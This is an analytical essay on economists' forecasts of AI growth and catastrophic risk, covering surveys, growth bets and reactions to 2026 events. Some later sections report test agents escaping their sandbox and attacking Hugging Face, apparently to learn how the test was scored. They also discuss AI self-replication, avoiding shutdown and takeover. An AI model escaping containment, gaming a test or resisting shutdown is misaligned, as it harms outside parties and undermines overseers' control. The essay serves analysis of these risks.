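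Cochrane set out his case more fully in a Cato Institute podcast with Ryan Bourne. He said that economists normally ask for evidence of a market failure before they recommend regulation, and that the signatories had offered none. He added that American unemployment was 4.1% and that past inventions had created more jobs than they destroyed. If AI does cause trouble in the labour market, he argued, governments can react when they see it. He also warned that a regulator with the power to approve models would use that power to censor their output, and that established AI companies have an interest in rules that keep competitors out.

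Cochrane's advice to wait makes sense for job losses, which governments can observe as they happen and partly compensate for afterwards, but much less sense for a disaster that nobody could reverse. He compared AI to early aeroplanes, which were dangerous but improved without a regulator telling Orville Wright what to do. But a plane crash kills only the people on board, and engineers can learn from it. Bourne found it striking that the signatories had put jobs, the danger for which Cochrane's argument is strongest, ahead of cyberattacks, fraud and military misuse.

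Smith refused to sign because he thought his name would end up attached to whatever policies the organisers proposed later. He also thinks steering is impossible because inventors can't tell in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists, but hospitals then hired more of them. Smith thinks a panel of experts picking good and bad kinds of AI would hand out rewards and punishments more or less at random.

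Acemoglu told Cowen that he has never wanted a regulator to decide which AI is good for workers and forbid the rest. He hopes mainly to change what entrepreneurs aim for, with public policy in a supporting role. In his July essay, he recommends taxing labour and capital at the same rate, subsidising demonstration projects, taxing digital advertising and building a market for high-quality data. The equal tax rates are the best answer to both critics. If the tax system makes a machine cheaper than a worker, removing that advantage corrects an existing distortion, and nobody has to predict what any invention will do.

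Smith's objection applies more strongly to subsidies. Johnson's model for them is the $1 million prize that the American military's research agency offered for a self-driving car in 2004, which helped to start an industry. The prize shows that a government can push technology towards a goal it has chosen. But a driverless car replaces a driver, so it is an odd example to use for AI that helps workers.

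Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's longtime co-author and business partner, gave a gentler refusal. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, written as geekway, he thought the letter's "may" was too weak and would have said AI is likely to become radically more powerful. He replaced the letter's passage on steering with a call for the ability to respond quickly to whatever problems arise. A reader replied that Congress had done nothing about social media's harm to children in more than a decade and was unlikely to respond quickly to AI.

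The organisers had made a similar point at the launch, when Korinek warned that, with so little time to adapt, "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". This is a good reason to prepare early, but it isn't a reason to prefer either McAfee's version or the original, because both involve preparing early.

### Signatures and fear

Smith declined to sign, but he wrote in the same article that AI presents "a very severe security threat" and that people must act on it. Hassabis is also not on the 2026 list, although he signed the extinction statement in 2023 and said in April that AGI would be like ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed. Cowen signed but still rejects the case for doom.

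Acemoglu is the clearest example. In the essay he published the same month, he said that extreme fear of AI as a force that could destroy or enslave humanity was misplaced and was misleading people about how to develop the technology. His signature therefore should not be counted as support for the view that AI poses a catastrophic risk.

The 2,000 or so names are good evidence that economists can now talk about an AI transformation without embarrassment. The 2023 sentence is better evidence of concern about catastrophe, because nobody could sign it honestly while thinking the risk of extinction was negligible. But it doesn't show how large the signatories thought the risk was. Someone who agreed with Jones that a 1% chance justifies large sacrifices could have signed as sincerely as someone who put the chance at 50%.

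## How far apart are the forecasts of economists and AI researchers?

The July statement did not require signatories to say how likely an AI transformation was. A few months earlier, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had asked economists and people who work on AI for probabilities, using the same questions for both groups. Ezra Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his co-authors include Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell.

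The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Some of the economists specialise in AI or technological change, and others are simply prominent, including Nobel laureates. Of the AI experts, 27 work in industry and 25 on policy, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*

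Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI in 2030 and forecast the economy in each. The table shows the economists' answers. The last column is their forecast of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025. The forecasts in that column are from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, which took them from the paper.

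| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Average probability | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Less than in the moderate scenario | 39% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | Finish coding tasks that take a person five days, write good novels, help run laboratories | 47% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | Beat everyone at many tasks, run a business as well as a competent chief executive, control robots that do nearly all housework and factory work | 14% | 55.0% |

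The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, and the economists gave them 61%. Most economists in the survey therefore can't be assuming that AI will stay roughly as it is.

Neither economists nor AI experts expect the economy to change much. The median forecast in every group, including the AI experts, was growth of 2.5% a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the usual official and private forecasts as 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Cowen also expects 2.5%, while Acemoglu's estimate would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the usual forecasts.

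In the Forecasting Research Institute's post of the same name, the economists mostly gave reasons to expect delay. They said that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that ageing populations and trade wars will hold growth back whatever AI does.

The groups differ most over the rapid scenario. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in that scenario, which would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than growth of 2.5% would. The median economist also expects AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs and the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth. The AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in their most optimistic scenario, according to Noahpinion. After 25 years, growth of 5.3% would produce an economy about 54% larger than growth of 3.5% would. Karger and colleagues found that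 experts disagree about AI's effects mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because of disagreement about how soon it will arrive.

The public debate sounds far more extreme than the survey. Dario Amodei has talked of growth of 10 to 15% a year and Aschenbrenner of 30% or more, and AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found published estimates of AI's contribution ranging from 0.1% to 30% a year. This is probably partly because people with startling forecasts are more likely to publish them, while a median does not show them. It may also be because half of the survey's AI experts work on policy rather than at AI companies. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* concluded that when both sides have to forecast, the divide mostly vanishes "except where it matters most".

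In the same survey, 46% of the economists opposed a tax on computing power. This is a bad sign for Jones's proposal to tax AI chips, although the survey presented its tax as a response to AI's economic effects, while Jones wants his to fund safety.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, offered on X to bet against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15% above the record as of a year earlier. Measuring from the record means a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

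The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from Moll. If MacAskill wins, his money goes to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Noahpinion describes the fast-growth side as mostly AI researchers and the other side as mostly economists. That description fits the wider dispute better than these five bettors, since MacAskill is neither an AI researcher nor an economist and Moll put up only a sixth of his side's money.

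At odds of four to one, the fast-growth side breaks even if it wins 20% of the time. But an extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already 15% richer, so a bettor with a utility curvature of 2, whose income rises with the average, should want a probability of about 25%. (This doesn't apply to MacAskill's charity in the same way.) That is a high probability for a seven-year forecast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, so the two groups finished further apart than they began.

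Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll. But Moll could win the bet and still be wrong about a great deal. He would win $10,000 even if growth reached 12% a year, which is within the range Amodei predicted and would double the economy every six years.

### How one slow task holds up the rest

Moll and Imas (2026) explained the reasoning behind the bet in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026) quotes Alexander Imas, who is now at Google, as saying that he was on the sceptical side when ChatGPT came out, but that reasoning models changed his mind in late 2024. He started to think that AI could be as big as the Industrial Revolution, or bigger.

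He and Moll think that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Growth of 4.7% would double American incomes in 15 years, and growth of 16.6% would multiply them by ten. They recommend estimating how rich people will be in 15 years and calculating the growth rate from that, because most people would then choose a much lower rate.

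Some economists acknowledge that a textbook growth model can easily produce explosive growth. Normally, each extra machine adds less output than the one before because there are a limited number of people to work with it. If machines can do the people's work too, that limit disappears and the economy can keep reinvesting its output in more machines.

Moll and Imas argue that growth will reach double digits only if five things happen: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what machines make, firms have customers for the extra output and invest in producing it, AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy a lot of value, and AI automates research so that technology improves explosively. If each of these had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 8%. But they aren't independent, since an AI that can automate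 research would probably also speed up automation everywhere else. Joseph Carlsmith's chain of conditions for an AI catastrophe has the same problem.

A single slow task can limit the gains from automating other tasks. Suppose every patient at a clinic needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of care, and the staff work 400 hours a week in total. They can treat 200 patients a week. If software then does all the paperwork instantly and for free, they can treat 400. After that, even paperwork software that is a million times faster wouldn't let them treat more, because they already spend all their time on care.

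Economists call such tasks weak links. According to Money.it's *Perché l'impatto dell'AI sulla crescita economica sarà molto limitato?* (2026), the idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also of Stanford, built weak links into a growth model this year and calibrated it to several decades of past automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that their model puts output 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Under other assumptions, growth in the same model rises past 20% and towards infinity. The choice to use past automation as a guide matters a lot. Earlier machines took over tasks one at a time because engineers had to design a machine for each task. If AI can learn new tasks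 by itself, the old pace may be a poor guide to the new one.

Demand can also hold growth back. In The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an Oxford researcher argues that AI might double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about a fifth of the American economy, but that this would raise total output by only 20%. Even that estimate is generous, because it requires people to buy twice as many contracts and bank loans. If people wanted everything in the same proportions as before, about 44% of the workers in those sectors would move to other sectors, and total output would rise by only 11%.

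Anthropic's own economic model gives a similar result in its middle scenario. In that scenario, according to Financial Express, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but GDP is only 8.3% higher than it would have been without AI, partly because companies don't use AI for everything it can do.

### Why others still expect an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including bottlenecks and regulation, and concluded that none decisively rules it out. They gave three reasons to expect it. First, AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Second, a larger workforce produces more ideas, and growth reinforces itself if society can turn the extra output into more AI workers. Third, automating many tasks within a short period would raise output sharply during that time.

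That last reason is a good answer to the clinic example, because a slow task limits how much output can rise in total but not how quickly it rises. If software began doing 30% of all work at no cost and people moved to the other 70%, output could rise by 43%. Spread over 20 years, that would add less than 2 points a year to growth. If it happened in two years, growth would be about 20% a year, and MacAskill would win his bet. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that automating about 30% of tasks can push growth above 20% in a model built by the research group Epoch AI.

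The limit also rises quickly as the share of work left to humans shrinks. If care took up only a tenth of the clinic's time, software that did everything else would let it treat ten times as many patients. So someone who expects AI and robots to do 99% of work can believe that weak links limit growth and still expect enormous growth.

In a lecture in Bangkok in October, Jack Clark of Anthropic stressed the feedback in research, arguing that AI helps scientists make discoveries, which improve technology and infrastructure, which in turn make better AI possible (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). Research has weak links of its own, such as experiments that take years, and these are the real point of disagreement between Clark and the economists.

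None of this has persuaded many people on either side. The Asterisk article, by a sceptic who debated explosive growth in the same magazine in 2023, attributes this to weak arguments on both sides. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check. People therefore fall back on their earlier beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI. That explanation seems right to me for growth in 2050, but much less so for the next few years, when the statistics will start to support one side.

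### What economists have said about extinction

Surveys of economists mostly ask about growth, and readers can infer little about catastrophe from growth forecasts. In the 2026 survey's published results, existential risk appears only among the reasons some economists gave for expecting extreme outcomes, alongside war and social collapse. In *AI and Growth*, the Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent economists, asked its panels whether adopting AI would substantially raise growth. Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast the risk of extinction, but its results compare superforecasters with specialists in each danger and don't report economists separately. None of the three provides economists' own probability of an AI catastrophe.

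The growth forecasts allow a rough guess at an upper limit on the probability economists give to extinction. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in 2050, which leaves about a 10% chance of growth below 1%. Extinction ought to count as growth below 1%, so this economist presumably puts its probability under 10% even if AI advances fast. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of the rapid scenario gives at most 1.4%. But in forecasting GDP, economists may have assumed that humanity would survive. The limit is also higher than the 1% risk that Jones thinks would justify large and costly action.

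*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, is the most careful attempt to find out why people disagree about the danger from AI. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

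Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of increased attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

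Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without one. Still, the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

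Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

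This is only indirect evidence about economists, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their forecasting records or their knowledge of the subject, and for disagreeing strongly. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and by other effective altruists. The sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly resembles the economists' reasons for expecting 2.5% growth, but economists could share that assumption without sharing an estimate of 0.12%.

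### Slow growth doesn't have to mean low risk

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to both explosive growth and extinction. Some economists who expect little growth from AI also expect little danger from it. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson doubts that AI's gains in mathematics and coding will carry over to most other work. If he is right, AI will add less to growth and be less able to take control.

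Someone who expects weak links to slow growth could still worry about a disaster. An economy needs nearly all its tasks to go well, so one slow task can hold back output, but a disaster may need only one thing to go wrong, as when failed O-rings destroyed a space shuttle. Weak links also hinder attackers, since someone who wants to release a pathogen still has to make it, but the tasks that slow an attacker need not be the ones that slow the economy.

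Moll and Imas doubt a growth explosion partly because damaging cyber incidents could slow growth. The Oxford researcher in The Korea Times dismisses the growth forecasts as an illusion but still wants governments to cooperate on the risks. In the article that Huxiu translated in August, Jones expects weak links to delay faster growth for decades, but also writes that cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous weapons deserve serious attention.

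GDP can miss dangerous progress altogether, and Nordhaus's indicators could too. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that growth is a poor guide to how far technology has advanced when comparing different possible futures. High growth doesn't prove safety either. If a disaster killed 14% of Americans within a year and machines kept total output unchanged, GDP per person would rise by 16%, and the fast-growth side would win Moll's bet.

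Rosenberg and colleagues found that AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong crux for either group. The economists in Karger's study mostly expect capable AI but doubt that the economy will absorb it quickly. Two of them could both forecast growth of 2.5% while one puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 10%.

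## Did new capabilities and the incidents of 2026 move economists on catastrophe itself?

How individual economists responded when AI did something new or alarming is better evidence of how much they fear a catastrophe than growth forecasts, which reveal little about it. When an economist says that a particular result changed his mind, it probably did, at least in part. If his view changed after an event but he didn't say why, the cause could be a new employer or an argument he had been considering for years. People also like to think that they follow the evidence, so the most convincing cases are those in which an economist wrote down a forecast beforehand and later admitted that it had failed.

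Alexander Imas says reasoning models convinced him that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. That is a change in his view of AI's power, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind about catastrophe.

### An A for GPT-4

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson at George Mason, likes to bet publicly on his opinions. ChatGPT got a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. In January 2023, Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, bet him $500 that by the end of January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, agreed to hear appeals about the marking.

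GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader gave it the same exam. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan said he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He didn't concede the bet, but he gave himself a 10 to 15% chance of winning by luck.

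Caplan first suspected that the answers were in GPT-4's training data, so he gave it a new exam from a different course. GPT-4 scored 74, and 50 was enough for an A. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan introduced the results with the Bible story of Doubting Thomas.

Caplan is one of the clearest cases of an economist changing his mind because of evidence. He had bet at even stakes that AI would fail, which made sense only if he thought failure more likely than not. Three months later he thought success was 85 to 90% likely, and he named the exam as the reason. A reader of his first post had already pointed out that anyone who applies his base rate to every invention will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every important one until it is obvious.

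Caplan didn't extend the lesson very far. He called GPT-4 "the exception that proves the rule", and in a later bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, he still expected AI to take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. The bet covers both extremes because Karnofsky expected AI to have a dramatic effect but couldn't decide whether it would be good or bad. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined chance of the two extremes is one in six.

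### A bet on extinction, paid in advance

Caplan's opinion of the risk of extinction hasn't changed. In 2017 he made a bet about it with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, because a pessimist who wins such a bet can't collect afterwards. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan reports that Yudkowsky badly wanted to lose, and hoped that Caplan's record of never losing a public bet would help humanity survive.

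In effect, the optimist lends money to the pessimist, who does not have to repay it if the world ends. Doubling the money in 13 years takes a real interest rate of 5.5%, and Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. They have so far; long-term inflation-linked bonds yielded about 3% in August 2026.

Nobody else took up the offer for nine years, until Greg Colburn did in April 2026 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Caplan paid him $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. That is an interest rate of about 21% a year, roughly the rate on a credit card.

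A safe bond paying 3% after inflation would turn $250 into about $279 by 2030. Colburn gains on average only if his expected repayment is less than that, so he must think the chance of extinction by then is above 44%. Caplan gains on average if he thinks it is lower, but even someone who put the chance as high as 20% should take his side. At a 1% risk, the fair repayment is about $282, which is only $3 more than the bond would pay. A lender would charge much more than that for the ordinary risk that a stranger doesn't repay. Bets like this can therefore distinguish Caplan's view from Yudkowsky's but not from Chad Jones's.

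The terms also leave out much of what people fear. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if an engineered pandemic had killed 90% of humanity or machines had permanently taken control.

Caplan accepted in April that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected. He added that people who fear doom should therefore find his defeat even easier to foresee, but he still scoffs at the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. These views are consistent, because an A in labour economics shows that a system is capable, not what goals it would pursue if nobody could stop it. Still, Caplan was just as scornful about capability, and a few exam answers proved him wrong. He has less reason to be confident this time, especially since he dismisses the idea with "Bah!" and gives no argument.

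### The summer and autumn of 2026

Economists have since had more to react to. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI worked out on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the test, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

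In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, resigned from Anthropic and accused his former employers of racing to build something that could destroy humanity. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) describes him telling a television interviewer that humans might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, told viewers not to worry about that scenario, but he thought Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies believe. At about the same time, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

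Dario Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* summarises the proposal as independent evaluators inside the companies, then coordination between laboratories in democracies, and eventually an international agreement that includes China. Amodei told CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

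Amodei said he had become more worried because of the Hugging Face attack and the possibility that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But he runs an AI company and had feared a catastrophe for years, so his statement is not evidence of what economists think.

### Hanson's unaligned descendants

Robin Hanson disagrees with people worried about AI partly over what would count as a disaster. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias, spring 2023), he assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed at roughly the same speed as technology and the economy, and that this speed will rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so. A person with 50 years left to live could then see as much change as the world has seen since classical Athens, and would share the world with more powerful descendants who held very different values. Hanson deliberately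 calls these descendants "unaligned", whether or not they are machines.

Hanson thinks the fear that one AI will suddenly improve itself and kill everyone is close to this. He sees three differences. The AI is made of metal and mathematics instead of flesh, though he questions whether that can matter so much. The change is much faster, which he finds implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it has overtaken. Most of his readers replied that even strange human descendants would share more of what people value today, but Hanson thought they could not explain why. One commenter complained that he had hardly mentioned the most important difference, that all humans die in one of the two stories.

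Hanson doesn't promise that people would be safe, however. He hopes older minds could retire and live off their investments, but says this is far from assured. If catastrophe includes a permanent loss of human control, he already expects something close to it, with or without AI. He is more afraid that voters will see the future too clearly and stop it, as he believes they stopped nuclear energy. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, August 2023), he called AIs humanity's "mind children" and argued that people must free them to choose what they will become. Hacking incidents can't show whether it would be a loss if these AIs replaced people.

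His case against a sudden takeover rests on factual claims that events can support or weaken. He has argued that a takeover would require a very large jump in technology that improved abilities across the board and that one project kept secret for a long time. Each of these conditions is rare, and all three together are rarer still. He also thought that owners who heavily test and monitor a profitable AI would be unlikely to miss a radical change in its values.

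The July attack weakens the point about monitoring. OpenAI was testing the agents when they escaped, and it still took a week to connect them with the break-in. But the agents had not changed their values in the way Hanson meant, since they were pursuing the goal the test had given them, and none of them made a sudden leap in ability. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that his view of intelligence could change if he saw examples of big, lumpy innovations, in which a single advance greatly improves a system's performance. The Navier–Stokes claim may be such an example, but a proof doesn't show whether one new idea or years of small improvements produced it.

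In the same conversation, Hanson worried that if many people raised the alarm too early, the public would learn to ignore it before the danger became acute. American opinion in September 2026 suggests this hasn't happened. Noahpinion describes polls in which majorities in both parties worry about existential risk from AI and think AI is moving too fast.

Hanson's view seems to have changed little by September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his response, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarised one of the book's arguments as the claim that how a mind evolved or was trained tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. He objected that such reasoning counts against change in general.

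Hanson's remarks in newsletters this autumn concern other subjects. *AI #185* quotes his guess that 12% of voters in the 2028 presidential election will consult a language model. In *AI #191*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him wondering how AI companies would respond if people put AIs in charge of something important and powerful people wanted the systems slanted their way. That question is closer to Daron Acemoglu's fears about politics than to Yudkowsky's about extinction.

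### Noah Smith's doomsday virus

Noah Smith, an economist by training, was clearly worried about AI in 2026, but his posts are poor evidence that the year's events caused his concern. By July he was calling AI a severe security threat, and in September he wrote two posts about how it could kill everyone. In March 2024 he had explained why people would keep well-paid jobs in a world of very capable machines, but that article was about wages, so it doesn't show what he thought about extinction at the time. In one of the September posts on his blog, Noahpinion, he says the fears of AI researchers had been common knowledge in his social circle for years. He lists the Navier–Stokes result and the Hugging Face attack as possible reasons why Coxon's resignation got so much attention, but he doesn't say that either changed his own mind.

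The threat he finds credible is a biological weapon. In his main scenario, an angry teenager uses a superintelligent AI to design a world-ending virus and get a laboratory to make it. He thinks a swarm of rogue agents might do the same to cheat on a test. This second scenario draws on the July attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how a test was scored.

Smith offers this story to persuade other people. Doubters keep asking how software inside a computer could kill people outside it, and he considers this a good question that AI researchers tend to neglect. They assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way. He expects the public to worry more once it hears a plausible method. Smith's story does not provide the quantitative model that Cowen asked for.

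Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligence could design such a virus, because the necessary data about living things don't exist. Smith urges readers not to listen to them. He argues that experts judge a task by how hard it is for humans, and that they have been wrong before. People failed for decades to make computers understand language, and then language models did it. Forecasters had also given AI only a small chance of solving Navier–Stokes anytime soon.

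These examples don't really answer the biologists, because language models had the text of the internet to learn from and mathematicians can check a proof without an experiment. If AI lacks biological data that nobody has collected, more intelligence may not supply it. Smith argues more convincingly that underestimating AI is more dangerous in biology, where it might help to cause an extinction, than in mathematics, where it leads only to a surprising theorem. Even if the biologists have a 95% chance of being right, the remaining 5% is enough to justify his first recommendations, which are better security at biology laboratories and closer policing of people who modify pathogens. Neither measure requires slowing AI down, though he thinks that would probably help too.

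Smith also takes the companies' call for a slowdown as a clear sign that they are sincere, because it would let newer competitors catch up. But a rule that bound every developer would instead protect the leaders' position, a danger John Cochrane warned about in July. Alberto also notes that some people suspect Amodei's essay was marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Still, the companies' heads were warning about extinction well before this, so Smith is probably right that they are sincere.

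His other idea for winning people over is to get China to take part. He called it "an incredibly reasonable concern" that Chinese companies would overtake American ones during a slowdown, because he thinks the United States is only just ahead.

Even so, he wrote in his 18 September post that he leaned towards the economists' more measured expectation of growth rather than the technologists', though he remained prepared for a pleasant surprise.

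### Other economists react

Among economists, a Harvard professor of economics and public policy responded most directly to the July attack, in an August column that Business Standard carried. He called the break-in a stark warning to Washington and Beijing. He conceded that the agents did no serious harm and that the test was unrepresentative, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' safeguards. In his view, the agents had not exactly gone rogue, since they were doing what the test required as efficiently as they could. He blamed human error and hubris, and compared the episode to the unproven theory that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory.

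He therefore argued that safety matters more than AI's effects on employment or inequality, an unusual ranking for an economist. Regulators will make mistakes, he wrote, but people can correct a rule that is too strict, whereas they may be unable to undo the consequences of rushing. Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a similar conclusion with a model in 2023. He also reversed the usual argument about China. If China can copy or steal every American breakthrough, winning the race brings no lasting advantage, so both countries would do better to negotiate, as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War.

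This is a good reply to people who want to race for a permanent lead, but a weaker one to those who fear that China would use a pause to take the lead. The tone of the *Global Times* did not suggest that the Chinese government wanted to negotiate. By the test for influence, the column is fairly strong evidence that the attack prompted an economist to write about loss of control, but weaker evidence that he changed his mind, because he doesn't say what he believed in June.

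On 16 September, four days after Amodei's essay, Cowen responded to that month's alarm by pointing to the bond market again. *Wednesday assorted links* (Cowen, 2026) shared a post arguing that "bond interest rates would go to the moon" if the future were all or nothing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the same argument in January 2023, and it can't show whether the July attack should raise someone's estimate of the risk from 1% to 3%. Cowen added no comment on the attack.

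Tabarrok's response is harder to interpret. On 19 September, Tabarrok (2026) reprinted a long passage by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, adding only the title, which he adapted from Aaronson's words. Aaronson writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that "you and I were wrong about it". He says he changed his mind because, if he had seen the past few weeks' news 20 years ago, he would have recognised it as the start of a singularity.

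Aaronson's statement would easily pass the test, but he is not an economist. Tabarrok evidently thought his readers should see it, but economists often share things they disagree with, and he has not said that he was wrong too. Aaronson also does not predict extinction. He writes that there is still enormous uncertainty about what life with AI will be like, and that much depends on whether people can direct it towards human flourishing. Someone could agree with his whole statement and still bet, as Caplan has, that humanity will be here in 2030.
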